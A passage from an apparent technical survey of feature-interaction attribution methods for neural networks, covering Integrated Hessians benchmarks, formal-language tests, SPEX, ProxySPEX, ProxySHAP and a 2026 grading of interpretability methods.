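
Integrated Hessians correctly finds no interaction in the average and detects the interaction in the AND unit, which CD misses. But it gives each feature of the product a main effect of 0.25, although neither has any effect when the other is absent. It also scores the product and the AND unit differently, although their outputs match for all four combinations of present and absent features, because the two functions differ at intermediate values. Those values are meaningful for a temperature or a dose, but for text they are vectors partway between a word and a blank, which no sentence contains.

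Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians to a classifier that was 90.7% accurate on SST. In "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative score on its own but a large positive interaction with "funny". They also used the method on 12,362 tests of drug pairs on leukaemia cells. The presence of the drug venetoclax was the most important feature, but its effect varied from sample to sample. They traced part of this variation to a negative interaction with artemisinin. External data confirmed that the two drugs do less together than their separate effects would suggest.

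### Ten features and twenty interactions

To compare methods, Janizek and colleagues simulated data with 10 independent, normally distributed features. The target was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, chosen at random from the 45 possible pairs. Each version of the experiment used one form for all the interactions, either $\tanh(x_i+x_j)$, $\cos(x_i+x_j)$, a product, a maximum or a minimum. A ReLU network with three layers of 64 units explained over 99% of the variation.

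Each method then ranked the interactions, and the researchers removed them in order, starting with the highest ranked. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term in the target by random noise, because deleting both features would also delete their main effects. In $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_3x_4$, for example, deleting features 1 and 2 increases the error more than deleting 3 and 4, yet only 3 and 4 interact. After each removal, they retrained the network five times and measured its error, which should rise fastest for the method that ranks the largest interactions first.

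Integrated Hessians raised the error faster than ArchDetect, NID, the Hessian at the input and Singh and colleagues' version of CD, for all five forms. The text of the 2020 preprint claims that the method "outperforms all existing methods", but the caption of its main figure makes an exception for the approximate Shapley Interaction Index. The 2021 journal version corrects the text and reports that Integrated Hessians performed about as well as both Shapley-based indices. The preprint also tests the methods more directly by comparing their scores with the true interactions on two five-feature datasets, where Integrated Hessians had the highest rank correlation.

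The test puts NID at a disadvantage. The other methods rank interactions separately for each example, while NID has one ranking for the whole network, so the researchers removed the same interaction from every example. Suppose the target includes $0.1x_1x_2 + 0.2x_3x_4$. At the input (2, 2, ½, ½), the first term is 0.4 and the second is 0.05, so a local method should remove the first. A perfect global ranking would put the second higher because its coefficient is larger. NID therefore couldn't match a good local method even if it ranked the coefficients perfectly. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to explain individual predictions, but it doesn't measure how well NID separates the 20 interacting pairs from the other 25. Averaging the local scores over the data and computing an AUC for every method would measure that.

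CD has no such disadvantage, because it is also a local method. Its poor result here is stronger evidence against its interaction scores than the sentiment tests are for them, because the true interactions were known and the network had learned them. This evidence does not extend to the original CD for LSTMs, which the experiment did not include.

### Computation time

Janizek and colleagues timed the methods with 5, 50 and 500 features, scoring every pair of features for 1,000 examples on a network with five layers of 128 units. In the preprint, they report that Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features but scaled much better. They could not finish the 500-feature test for the Shapley Interaction Index, even with an approximation that used only 200 samples, and estimated that the test would take 1,000 hours.

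They attribute the difference to other methods needing a separate run for each pair, whereas graphics processors can compute a whole Hessian in parallel. This explanation applies to CD, which has to score 124,750 pairs and 500 single features for each example, or about 125 million scores for all 1,000 examples. It does not apply to NID, which needs no runs and produces the same ranking for every example, so a fair comparison would count the computation of that ranking once.

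### Formal languages with known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, used artificial languages to create text with known interactions. They generated strings from formal grammars and trained networks to classify them perfectly, which required learning the grammar's dependencies between symbols. They then checked whether each method gave those dependencies the highest scores. They tested general methods, including Archipelago, Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-based indices, but not NID or CD. Some methods recovered the rules, but only in certain configurations, and the choice of baseline was important.

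This is a better test of the explanation than most because the network has perfect accuracy, so a low score for the explanation is unlikely to mean that the network failed to learn the rule. The network could still reach the right answer in a way the researchers did not expect, but the dependencies must affect its output somehow.

### SPEX

All these methods require a lot of computation when a text has hundreds of words. For 1,000 features, ArchDetect would need about a million runs, and there are more than eight trillion possible groups of five. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues at Berkeley, including Bin Yu, who co-wrote the original CD paper, presented a method for inputs of this size. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses altered inputs designed to find them without listing all the candidates.

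They treat the model's output as a function $f(S)$ of the set $S$ of features that remain after masking the others. For a classifier, the output is usually a logit. For generated text, it is a measure of how likely the model finds its original answer after the masking. Any such function is a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set $T$ of features:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

The sign depends on whether $S$ contains an even or odd number of the features in $T$. For a pair, $4F(\{i,j\})$ is the two-feature test averaged over every combination of the other features. In the earlier example $x_1x_2x_3(1-x_4)$, this average is ¼ for features 1 and 2, so SPEX could find the interaction that ArchDetect misses by testing only two contexts.

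Roughly, SPEX chooses masks that let it add the coefficients together in 256 groups. If only a few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. To find which features that coefficient involves, SPEX reverses the masking of certain features in all the masks. For example, reversing feature 3 changes the coefficient's sign only if its set includes feature 3. Testing each feature this way would take 1,000 reversals for 1,000 features. SPEX needs only about 50 because it reverses combinations of features, which it chooses using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. It repeats the process with three different groupings, which helps it separate large coefficients that share a group in one of them.

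With the settings in the paper, this takes roughly 38,000 runs for 1,000 features and 25,000 for 100. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP. The features were words or sentences. They measured *faithfulness*, the share of the variation in the model's output across 10,000 new random masks that the explanation predicts. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features one at a time, and on short inputs it was competitive with methods that check every interaction.

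Each random mask removes about half the features, so for a 400-word review nearly all masks remove between 180 and 220 words. A high score therefore shows that SPEX predicts the model's behaviour on text missing about half its words, which may differ from its behaviour on the original. A second test stays closer to the original text by removing only the few features that an explanation ranks highest. On long inputs, removing the features SPEX ranked highest changed the output more than removing those ranked highest by single-feature methods.

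HotpotQA also allows a partial check against human knowledge, because its questions require facts from several sentences and people have marked those sentences. SPEX's ten strongest interactions consisted of marked sentences more often than those of the other interaction methods. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But this measure counts a pair of marked sentences as correct whether or not the model combines them, so it mainly shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences.

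In another example, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

SPEX assumes that few interactions matter and can fail if many do. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, supports this assumption. In the language models it examined, a small fraction of interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero.

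### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping Berkeley group, reduced the number by returning to MADEX's idea of training a surrogate on masked inputs. Its surrogate is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The trees' Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly, so extracting interactions from the surrogate adds no further error, whereas NID might add some.

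Trees suit this task because interactions among many features in language models usually come with interactions among fewer of them. If three words interact strongly, some of the pairs among them tend to have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues took the strongest coefficients for 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, and found that the sets with one feature fewer were also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. A tree is built one split at a time, so it can find an interaction among a few features first and then add more.

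They tested the method on these inputs:

| Task | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 to 512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64 to 128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| DROP | 256 to 512 words | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Image captions | 60 to 85 words and image patches | CLIP |

For $n$ features, the experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, which is about 4,100 to 16,400 for a 256-word review. On the film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the whole process was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP. Across the four tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso that gave each feature one score.

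The tree surrogate works less well when a large interaction has no smaller ones to build on. In XOR, the average output is ½ whether the first feature is on or off, so splitting on that feature alone does not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on such functions. They also warn that if the trees do not match the model, the interactions found in the trees may not be the ones the model uses.

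ProxySPEX can also treat attention heads as features. Butler and colleagues switched off sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads, especially within the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in later layers. Using these interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than choosing them with a lasso. The experiment measured joint effects between heads, which the published tests of CD-T did not.

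Finding the most important heads may not require measuring interactions, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) scored heads one at a time in Llama 3.1 8B to find those needed for mathematics problems. Switching off the top five heads it found with 300 evaluations had an effect comparable to switching off the top five that ProxySPEX found with 500. The simpler method searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only 96. However, ProxySPEX had a tenth of the evaluations that its inventors had used for three layers, so the test does not show how it performs with the full number.

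### Correcting the surrogate

A surrogate's interactions differ from the model's wherever the two disagree. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with a method called ProxySHAP. It uses the fact that these interaction scores are linear. If $\hat f$ is the surrogate, the score of a group $S$ is

$$I_S(f) = I_S(\hat f) + I_S(f - \hat f)$$

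ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly from the trees and estimates the second by sampling. Its tree calculation is also much faster than ProxySPEX's, which can need four times as much computation for each additional level of a tree.

The correction doesn't always help, because the sampling error can be larger than the surrogate's error. For Shapley interactions of up to $k$ features, the bound on the estimate's variance grows with $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of features. The correction clearly improved scores for pairs when there were few features, but worsened some scores for larger groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, so explanations of long documents usually have to rely on the surrogate alone. Across 54 datasets that included tables, text and images, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX with both small and large numbers of runs.

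### Yu's assessment of CD-T and SPEX

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, November 2026) grades several methods that Yu helped develop. Its five tiers are, in order, basic accuracy and relevance, expert review, stable and unambiguous results, performance on many datasets, and predictions that new experiments confirm.

CD-T partly met the first four tiers and did not address the fifth. Urologists reviewed its results on prostate cancer reports, but Sanchez and Yu point out that a circuit of attention heads describes a flow of computation, not a clinical reason. SPEX partly met the tiers for basic accuracy, expert review and range of datasets, and did not address the other two. Sanchez and Yu note that the HotpotQA annotations are a flat set, while SPEX's results are combinations.

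They gave their highest grades to iterative random forests, which look for features that repeatedly occur on the same path in decision trees. In a study of an inherited heart disease, the method suggested five genes and gene interactions, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them.
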